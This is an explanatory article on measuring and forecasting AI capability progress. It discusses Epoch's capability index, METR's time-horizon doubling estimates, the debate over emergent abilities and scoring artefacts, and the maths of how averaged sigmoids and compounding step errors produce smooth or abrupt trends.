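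OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, when the same line gives about 168 and the interval runs from about 165 to 174. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that this model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have the top scores on the index, and thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that they are level. A score of 174 would be about five months ahead of schedule but still just inside the interval. One such result couldn't show that the pace had changed again, though several in a row could. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on a different composite index, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

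METR's trend is exponential, so METR describes it by how long the task horizon takes to double. In January 2026, METR published new estimates, based on a revised set of tasks, alongside the old ones. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
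| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest models from before 2023 on the revised tasks, so the top right figure relies on the old estimates for those models. The differences between the rows are large, since a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. A reference to "the METR trend" is therefore unclear unless it states which period it covers.

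Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, although the models hadn't changed. METR notes that the new figure is still within the old confidence interval, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In March 2026, after publishing these figures, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations.

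The two measures agree fairly well about the recent pace. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 130 days. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both measurements, then checked it on the rest. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation. This agreement is useful corroboration, but both measures rely on tasks such as coding, so they could miss the same things.

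### The edge of METR's tasks

METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to estimate the model's 50% horizon. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond them, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR measured how long people take on only 5 of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

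The effect was already visible with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR estimated its task horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. If horizons double every 89 days, the top and bottom of that range are about six months of progress apart.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Horizon growth could therefore have sped up or slowed down recently without METR's tasks showing it. The chart also lacks some recent models. Testing a model takes METR at least one to two weeks, and its list of recent models without a published horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

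For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would go to infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, it says, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A good exponential fit therefore doesn't rule out a ceiling that growth hasn't yet approached.

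### How much of the steadiness comes from the method

Plotting only record-setting models guarantees that the line never falls, and it leaves out disappointing releases. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133 on ECI, more than 11 points below the record, so it has no effect on the frontier trend. Leaving out such models is reasonable if the question is what the best available model can do. Several companies are competing to set records, so when one has a weak release, another may fill the gap.

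A single company's releases improve less steadily than the frontier. According to Epoch, Anthropic's Claude Opus models gained 5 points between November 2025 and February 2026, then only 1 point in the next ten weeks. A company's next model will therefore probably depart further from the trend than the frontier does.

Combining dozens of benchmarks smooths the index further, because a leap on one benchmark barely changes the overall score. Epoch warns that the index may also give a low score to a highly specialized model that is very capable within its domain.

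Redrawing the line when the pace changes may have the largest effect. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues fitted one straight line to the frontier, with a slope equivalent to about 13 ECI points a year. Epoch now fits two lines with very different slopes. Extending the older, flatter line to September 2026 gives a score of about 145, roughly 20 points below GPT-6 Astra's score. Scores follow each line fairly closely over the period it covers, but that wouldn't have helped a forecaster who didn't know the slope was about to change.

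Epoch sensibly put the break at the first reasoning models, because developers trained them in a new way. But the pace also changed among the models Epoch classes as non-reasoning. The record in that group rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year. A single slope of 6 points a year averages these two periods. The difference between them suggests that reasoning training may not explain the whole acceleration. The early scores are too uncertain to confirm this, since GPT-4's 90% interval is more than 9 points wide.

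Another change in the rate of progress would take time to recognize. If the rate doubled tomorrow to 28 points a year, the frontier would take about five months to rise above Epoch's current 90% interval. A run of models slightly above the trend line could be an earlier sign, but such a run could also happen by chance.

Horizons can also depart from their trend while the general index stays on it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* examines tasks that a model must do without first writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had made a median forecast that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The model has nearly saturated their tasks, so they can't rule out anything between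 8 minutes and an hour, but even 8 minutes is ahead of the forecast. The same model scored within about a point of its expected ECI.

Long extrapolations are much less certain than the close fits imply. Ho and colleagues extended their trend line three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks. The 95% confidence interval, calculated on the assumption that the trend would continue, ran from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

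### One ability or many

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a one-number index works only if this is true. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, it was 0.79, and for benchmarks of different kinds it was 0.68.

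These correlations arise partly because models have improved over time. Almost any test will rank GPT-2, from 2019, below a model from 2025, so scores on a benchmark that covers both will correlate with scores on others that cover a similar span. The correlations can be weaker when benchmarks only cover models released within a year of each other. A correlation of 0.73 therefore doesn't mean that scores on one test can reliably predict which of two current competitors will do better on another.

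Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for more than one pattern in benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

The first component accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive and of similar size, so it measures how well a model does across all the tests. The second was much smaller, and only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with components from random data. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to tests of video understanding and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the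 five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls it "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

The data set had many missing scores, and Epoch filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. This could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Still, one component captured half the variation, which is a lot across tests as different as graduate-level science questions and software repair.

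Epoch offers two explanations for the first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each requiring its own work. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

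Both readings have precedents. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialized systems at many language tasks. The Broward County experiment also fits the deep reading, since nobody had built the models for that task.

Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), and this didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, though that data could also improve performance on other tasks.

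The most direct test would be to give models tasks unlike anything in their training. Scores that followed general capability would support the deep reading. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell which tasks are unlike them. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make unusual tasks seem less related to general ability than they are.

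Newer results fit a mixture of the two. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch also calculates separate indices for maths, software engineering and cyber. A maths score of 170 means a model does as well on maths benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 170. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on maths and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 on software engineering.

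The 6-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two domain scores equals about five months of general progress. GPT-6 Astra is about 40 points above the original GPT-4. Over several years, general progress is therefore far larger than the differences between domains, but those differences matter when comparing models released within a few months of each other.

If one ability drives progress in every domain, the index's trend should continue as long as developers can keep raising that ability, and skills that nobody has paid to improve should rise too. If there are many abilities, the trend depends on companies continuing to pay to improve all of them. Epoch sees no obvious limit to that strategy, but it would require continued growth in investment. A company could also shift money between domains and change what its next model was good at without much effect on the index.

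### Horizons in other domains

METR's main time-horizon measure covers software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used nine existing benchmarks to check whether time horizons grew similarly for other kinds of work.

Results for software, science questions and maths contests were similar. The best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. METR's own tasks were in the middle of this group. Horizons on a practice version of AIME, a US maths contest, had one of the fastest growth rates, doubling about every three months.

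Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, so METR described this domain as about two years behind. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, which take nearly two years at four months each. Clumsy tools may explain part of the gap. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

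Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's driving software, which METR measured using a separate method. At that rate, the measure grows by about half in a year, while in a domain with a four-month doubling time it grows eightfold. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but a model's abilities could grow exponentially in two domains and still fall steadily further behind in one of them.

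METR's estimates for several domains are rough. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve, so for those METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average from its own tasks. It tested this shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark for which it had more detailed results. The true slope was much steeper, so the shortcut turned modest gains at the top into large increases in the horizon and made the trend look faster than it was. Some benchmarks also lacked measurements of how long people take to do the tasks, and some estimated horizons fell outside the range of task lengths tested.

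A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This was true of LiveCodeBench and METR's own tasks, but barely true of questions about videos. On one video benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that small drop would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which reflects how little a video's length affects the difficulty of the questions. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

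The study covers models from 2025 and earlier, and models have since become better at using computers. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 82% on a test by the company Browser Use, but a percentage score doesn't measure how much of the gap in task length remains.

METR also suspects that benchmarks overstate progress in general. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models on similar ones, and researchers may choose subjects in which they expect rapid improvement. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills mostly absent from the nine benchmarks. Hong's recent test illustrates the difference between benchmarks and work. She gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

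## Which individual skills have appeared abruptly, and how often does it happen?

Because a capability index hides leaps on single tests, researchers have to look for abrupt gains one test at a time. The best-documented cases date from 2020 to 2022, when developers trained families of models that differed mainly in size and gave them all the same tests. In two later counts, models scored at chance for a while on about a third of tasks before they began to improve. That share depends heavily on the tasks, the scoring rule and how many model sizes lie between failure and success.

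### Three early cases

Ganguli and colleagues collected three examples of abrupt gains. The clearest is GPT-3's three-digit addition. The smaller models got almost no sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80% right.

Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, showed a similar jump on MMLU. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, not far above chance, and the full version with 280 billion scored 60%. The third example comes from Google models that write short programs. The model with 68 billion parameters solved its assigned problem with 6% of its programs, and the model with 138 billion did so with 13%. The share had hardly risen over the previous hundredfold increase in model size.

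Only the addition case clearly fits the definition of an abrupt gain, and even that gain followed a large increase in scale. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used nearly 14 times as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter version, and OpenAI trained no version of a size in between. The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate an increase this large takes about 19 months.

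The gap between model sizes is even wider for Gopher, whose second-largest version had 7 billion parameters, a fortieth of the full model's size, and scored close to chance. MMLU scores could have climbed steadily between those two sizes without anyone seeing it. There is no such doubt about the program-writing models, because their success rate doubled when their size doubled. The larger model still failed about seven times out of eight, so the gain was steep but fell well short of substantial success.

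### What counts as an emergent ability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They looked for tests on which models did no better than random guessing up to some scale and much better beyond it. Their definition sets no limit on the gap in scale between the models that fail and those that succeed, so Gopher's jump in performance across a 40-fold gap qualifies.

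One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when it saw one worked example. Its developers suspected the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and beat chance. GPT-3's lack of improvement with size was therefore not proof that further scaling wouldn't help.

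The scale at which a skill appears isn't fixed. Researchers at Google found that fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but made a 68-billion-parameter model better. Soon afterwards, another group saw the same benefit in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. They suggest better training data and design changes as possible reasons.

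Those 14 tasks come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. BIG-bench has its own numerical measure of breakthrough behavior, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), call the emergence score:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step)

The measure compares the total rise in results with the typical step, where a step is the change in result from one model to the next larger one. The sign is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest result does.

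If five models of increasing size score 2%, 3%, 2%, 3% and 80%, the total rise is 78 points and the typical step is 1 point, so the emergence score is 78. If they scored 2%, 6%, 14%, 30% and 80%, the last step would still be 50 points, but the emergence score would be only about 6. A perfectly even climb from 2% to 80% would get 4. The score therefore depends mostly on a long flat stretch before the leap. Testing several more tiny models that all score close to zero could raise it, even though the large models' abilities would be unchanged. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high score only as a hint of emergence, and they also used labels assigned by hand.

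### How many tasks show it

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by looking at how scores changed with model size. Their lists contain these numbers of tasks:

| Pattern | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent: near chance, then well above it | 67 | 32% |
| Smooth improvement | 58 | 28% |
| Flat: no model beat chance | 45 | 21% |
| Other, such as noisy results or scores unrelated to size | 40 | 19% |

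Among tasks that improved in a recognizable way, slightly more than half were emergent. Sorting them required judgement, because "near chance" has no exact boundary. Two of the researchers sorted the tasks together and labelled a task emergent only when both were confident. They also had few models to compare. On 42 of the 67 emergent tasks, the first model to beat chance was a version of PaLM, which came in only three sizes, each with roughly eight or nine times the compute of the next smaller one.

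It is hard to guess from the lists which skills will appear abruptly. Simple arithmetic improved smoothly, a modified form of arithmetic was emergent, and multi-step arithmetic stayed flat. Emergent tasks were most common in categories such as analogical reasoning, word meanings and social reasoning. They were relatively rare in mathematics, which surprised Wei and colleagues because some of the earliest examples of emergence were mathematical.

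Wei and colleagues called the tasks on which performance had stayed flat prime candidates for future emergence. One was a set of Python programming challenges. The following year, GPT-4 solved most of the Python problems in HumanEval, though these may be easier than the earlier challenges.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, approached the question from the other side and counted the tasks that improved predictably. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and checked whether scores followed a simple curve:

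y = a·e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score on the task, x is the model's loss on a held-out text, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- Inverse: scores fell as models improved overall.
- Nonmonotonic: scores changed direction along the way.
- Noisy: scores improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: scores showed no clear relationship to loss.
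- Breakthrough: scores followed a sigmoid, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat early part.

Breakthroughs are only one of the five groups that make up the 28 tasks, and that group could include tasks whose performance follows a fairly gentle sigmoid, so 61% should not be read as the share of skills that appear abruptly. All 28 tasks would be hard to forecast, but a task on which models get worse or change erratically poses a different problem from one on which they suddenly succeed. *Small-Scale Experiments* also treats 39% as the low end of what researchers have found.

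The pattern can change with the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a second group that had used ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first set of results and followed a clean scaling law in the second. The two groups had used different model designs and prompts, and the first had offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's models covered too narrow a range of loss for a trend to appear. Lourie and colleagues excluded a test of social reasoning because one group's software had marked it against a faulty answer key.

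Whether a skill appears abruptly therefore depends on the task, the family of models and the way of testing. Neither count can be used as a rate for today's releases, because both studies used models with little or no post-training. The largest of these models, PaLM, was also trained with only about a fortieth of the 10^26 operations that the biggest training runs now exceed.

### Does a task's last improvement predict its next?

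If some tasks were simply easier to improve than others, a task that improved a lot from one model to the next should tend to improve a lot again. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, tests this idea using published results for Gopher. It compares each task's improvement up to the 7-billion-parameter version with its improvement from there to the 280-billion-parameter version. The correlation was about zero, both on BIG-bench and on the separate subjects of MMLU.

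How much PaLM improved on a task between 8 and 62 billion parameters accounted for only 4% of the variation in how much it improved between 62 and 540 billion. Improvement on a task within the Gopher family also didn't predict improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla, DeepMind's next model.

Several commenters objected that scores on single tasks are too noisy for this analysis. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a model whose true accuracy is 50% can easily score 45% or 55%. The author replied that noise should produce a negative correlation between successive gains. If the middle model's score is 3 points too high by chance, its gain over the small model looks 3 points too large, and the large model's gain over it looks 3 points too small. If all three scores contained only independent noise of equal size, the correlation would be −0.5. The author did find a negative correlation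 among the smallest Gopher models.

One commenter answered that real differences between tasks raise the correlation while noise lowers it, so the two effects could cancel. The author thought this was unlikely to happen in every comparison. But the effects needn't cancel exactly, because with about 60 tasks, any true correlation between roughly −0.25 and 0.25 is hard to distinguish from zero.

Another commenter noted that noise also has less effect when the later gains are large. Suppose the gains up to the middle model are pure luck, with a typical error of 3 points in each score, and the true gains after that vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points. The correlation between the earlier and later gains is then only about −0.14. This could well describe MMLU, on which the smaller Gopher models scored close to chance.

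The finding shows that one recent gain, or the lack of one, was a poor guide to the next. We would expect this if scores on many tasks stayed near chance and then rose sharply at different scales. But the analysis compared raw scores from two or three models at a time, so it doesn't show that better methods would fail. Forecasts that use many small models, or the probability each model assigns to the right answer, have more information.

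### How much of the abruptness comes from the scoring?

The main criticism of the idea that skills appear abruptly comes from Schaeffer and colleagues. They found that more than 92% of the hand-labelled emergent abilities in BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. One requires the model's answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other requires the model to rate the correct option as most likely. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. Asking more questions also reduced the apparent jump, because small models that had seemed to score zero were occasionally right. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

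This means that GPT-3's jump in addition is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model, since an answer of several digits counts as wrong if any digit is wrong. It also weakens an earlier defence by Wei and colleagues, who had found that three jumps remained under partial-credit scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that two of the partial-credit rules, BLEU and ROUGE, can also turn small changes in error into large changes in score. The 92% figure is weaker evidence, because exact matching and multiple choice are standard scoring methods and would also be used for many of the tasks that improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, not that language models never have them.

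Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence for jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then plotted scores on 12 sets of questions against loss. Scores rose from the start on eight of the sets. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K maths problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

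Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability a model assigned to the correct answer and the Brier score. The turning point remained under both measures. The Brier score evidence is less clear because the score was already improving before that point, though Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the models were getting better at the task.

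These results help explain Gopher's leap. Du and colleagues saved copies of their three main models at regular intervals during training to see how scores changed between failure and success. After the turning point, MMLU scores rose gradually as loss fell. A skill that started late and then improved gradually would appear to leap in a family of models with a 40-fold gap in size. The skill really did start late, but much of the suddenness probably came from the missing sizes.

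Scores on multiple-choice tests can stay flat for another reason. A model picks the right option only when it rates that option above all the others, so raising the right option's probability may not improve the score if a wrong option's probability rises just as much. In three tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together through the smaller models and separated at about the scale where accuracy rose sharply. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) concludes that forecasting such scores also requires predicting how probability shifts among the wrong options.

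Another reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people who ask for a sum, a working program or a way into a computer network usually need the whole thing. If partial credit rises steadily while complete successes go from almost none to most attempts, the change is abrupt for those people, whatever happened inside the model. A skilled programmer might repair a nearly correct program, but a novice may get nothing from it. All-or-nothing measures are therefore often better for judging what a model lets people do, though continuous measures are better for forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want.

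### Since 2025

Researchers still disagree about how much of emergence is real. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) derives S-shaped jumps on long answers from a smooth scaling law for single tokens, which supports the critics. By contrast, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuous changes in small models, using continuous measurements of their internals instead of test scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, presents both emergent abilities and the argument that they are an artefact of scoring. *Small-Scale Experiments* offers the most defensible position, that a careful choice of measure removes some but not all of the irregularity.

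Recent surprises are harder to classify than GPT-3's improvement at addition. GPT-6 Astra's gain on tasks without written reasoning was not forecast and was well above the trend for such tasks, while its score on the general index stayed close to trend. But the gain wasn't strictly abrupt, because earlier models could already do shorter tasks of the same kind.

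## How can a smooth average hide steep curves in single domains?

An average can rise steadily even when the individual scores in it jump sharply, as long as they jump at different times.

### Adding up forty S-shaped curves

Suppose that scores in n domains follow sigmoids of the same steepness k, and that domain i has its midpoint at m_i. The average score at scale x is

average(x) = (1/n) × Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m_i)))

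where Σ means the sum over all the domains. Each domain goes from 0 to 100% over its whole climb, so it adds 1/n to the average. A larger k squeezes the climb into a shorter stretch of scale without changing its height.

Now let the midpoints lie evenly between a and b, a range of length R. With many domains the sum is close to an integral, which works out as

average(x) ≈ (1/(kR)) × ln[(1 + e^(k(x − a))) / (1 + e^(k(x − b)))]

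Well inside the range, e^(k(x − a)) is very large and e^(k(x − b)) is close to zero. The logarithm is then about k(x − a), so k cancels and the average is about (x − a)/R. The average rises by 1/R per unit of scale, however steep the individual curves are.

Suppose 40 domains have midpoints spread over ten orders of magnitude of training compute, one every quarter of an order. Each domain goes from 10% to 90% within half an order, which makes k about 8.8. Half an order is roughly a threefold increase in compute, or about nine months of growth at the recent rate. Over that half order, the average rises by 0.5/10, or 5 points. The domain that rose by 80 points contributes 80/40 = 2 of them. Its two nearest neighbours each complete about half their climb and contribute about 1.2 points each, and domains that are just starting or finishing contribute the rest. The average also rose by 5 points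 in the previous half order, so the single domain's leap isn't visible on its curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index mutes single leaps in much the same way, though it isn't a plain average.

The average in this example rises smoothly partly because the midpoints are evenly spaced. If the 40 midpoints fell at random within the ten orders, the rise per half order would typically vary between about 2.5 and 7.5 points. With 4,000 randomly placed midpoints, the variation would shrink to about a quarter of a point either way. A very smooth trend in an average of a few dozen tests therefore requires fairly evenly spaced midpoints or gentler curves than the ones in this example. Benchmark designers may create some of that even spacing by adding harder tests as models saturate the old ones.

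Because k cancels, we also can't infer k from the shape of the average. Forty domains that each took four orders of magnitude to go from 10% to 90% would produce almost the same line in the middle of the range. So a smooth index is compatible with abrupt gains in single domains, but it isn't evidence that any particular domain, such as hacking or virology, has a steep curve. The algebra takes the midpoints as given, so it doesn't show whether anyone can estimate them in advance. The next section covers that question.

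### Why the loss follows a power law

The same reasoning applies to loss, which is an average over tokens, but each piece is much smaller. A skill that affects one token in 100,000 barely changes the average, like the sums in the first section's example. If the loss on each of those tokens falls by 3 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), enough to raise the probability of the right token from 4% to 80%, the average falls by only 0.00003 nats, which is too little to notice even beside a forecast as accurate as Marin's.

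This explains why one skill is invisible in the loss, but not why the loss as a whole should follow a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They assume that predicting text requires a very long list of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. Models learn the most useful skills first. The share of tokens that depend on the k-th skill (k is now a position in the list) follows a power law:

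p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Let the loss on a token be b before the model learns the relevant skill and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills still has loss b on every token that depends on a later one. Adding up the shares of those later skills gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α × ζ(α+1))

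which is a power law in n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and loss is a power law in model size as well. The jumps are still there, but each removes only a fraction α/n of the loss that remains above a. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 on six models from the Pythia family. With that value, learning the thousandth skill would remove less than a hundredth of one percent of the remaining loss.

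They tested the idea on 500 artificial subtasks. Each required a small neural network to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit string of zeros and ones was odd or even. The positions differed between subtasks, and some subtasks were far more common than others. On each subtask the loss stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all 500 fell as a smooth power law. They had chosen the subtask frequencies to follow a power law, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't establish that ordinary text has the same structure.

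*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca et al., 2024) solves a simplified version of this problem exactly. In the model, each skill follows a sigmoid over training time, and its midpoint is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. On a logarithmic time axis, the rarer skill has the same curve, moved to the right, and the sum of all the curves, weighted by frequency, is a power law. After the researchers set one constant using the first skill, the model predicted when a small network would learn the next four. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani et al., 2025) derives a similar result, in which many abrupt learning curves on different timescales add up to a smooth scaling law.

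### Does real language look like this?

Early evidence from language models was mixed. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss dropped at a single size for some tokens, but at several sizes for most. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, but concede that it might be simpler to treat the whole process as gradual.

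A much larger test supports the idea of staggered midpoints. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of real text. They fitted a sigmoid to the loss on each token in a validation set to find its midpoint. They then gave every token the same average curve, centred on its own midpoint, and added the curves up. The result closely matched the rate at which the real loss fell, whether plotted against training steps, data or model size. As in the forty-domain example, the steepness of the curves mattered little compared with the spread of their midpoints.

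They also changed the training mix midway through a run to favour text with many tokens that were about to be learned, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. That makes the midpoints less likely to be just a by-product of the curve fitting. But a sigmoid can also fit a fairly gentle slope, and Wang and colleagues use it only to pick out the main drop in a noisy curve.

Even the loss on a single token can hide several drops. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small model to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by how the loss on each one changed revealed only which digit the model was predicting. They found the skill of carrying a digit when they also separated the loss by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving.

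A smooth loss curve is not in itself evidence of hidden steps. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the curve's exponent without assuming discrete skills. It uses two measurements of the text: how quickly the next token becomes easier to guess as the context gets longer, and how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. The predictions agreed well with the loss curves of models trained on two small collections of text.

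The all-or-nothing theory usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025). *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent, when some build on others. Researchers have still found it useful, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends it to cases where developers are running out of new text. Repeating the same text doesn't add rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique data there is.

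Findings about tokens also may not carry over to domains. A domain such as programming draws on many skills with different midpoints, so its score is an average too and can be smooth for the same reason an index can. Michaud and colleagues expect gradual progress on a task when models learn its skills at different times, and a breakthrough when it depends on one skill or on several that models learn at about the same time.

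### Tasks that need every step

The smoothing depends on partial credit, because each new skill has to add to the score. But when a task counts only if every step is right, a model that gets each of n independent steps right with probability p completes it with probability p^n, as in the earlier twenty-step calculation.

| Success per step | 8-step task | 32-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% |
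| 95% | 66% | 19% |
| 98% | 85% | 52% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% |

A test of single steps would show a model improving from 90% to 99%, which looks like a benchmark close to saturation. Over the same interval the 32-step task goes from near failure to success on most attempts. (Thirty-two is also the number of steps in a simulated network attack that the section on cyber capabilities describes.)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task a model can complete with probability s:

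H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with a 50% chance of completing a task of H steps can handle 34 steps if its chance of getting each step right, p, is 0.98, 69 steps if p is 0.99, and 138 if p is 0.995. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete at that success rate. Time horizons can therefore keep growing exponentially while gains on short tests shrink.

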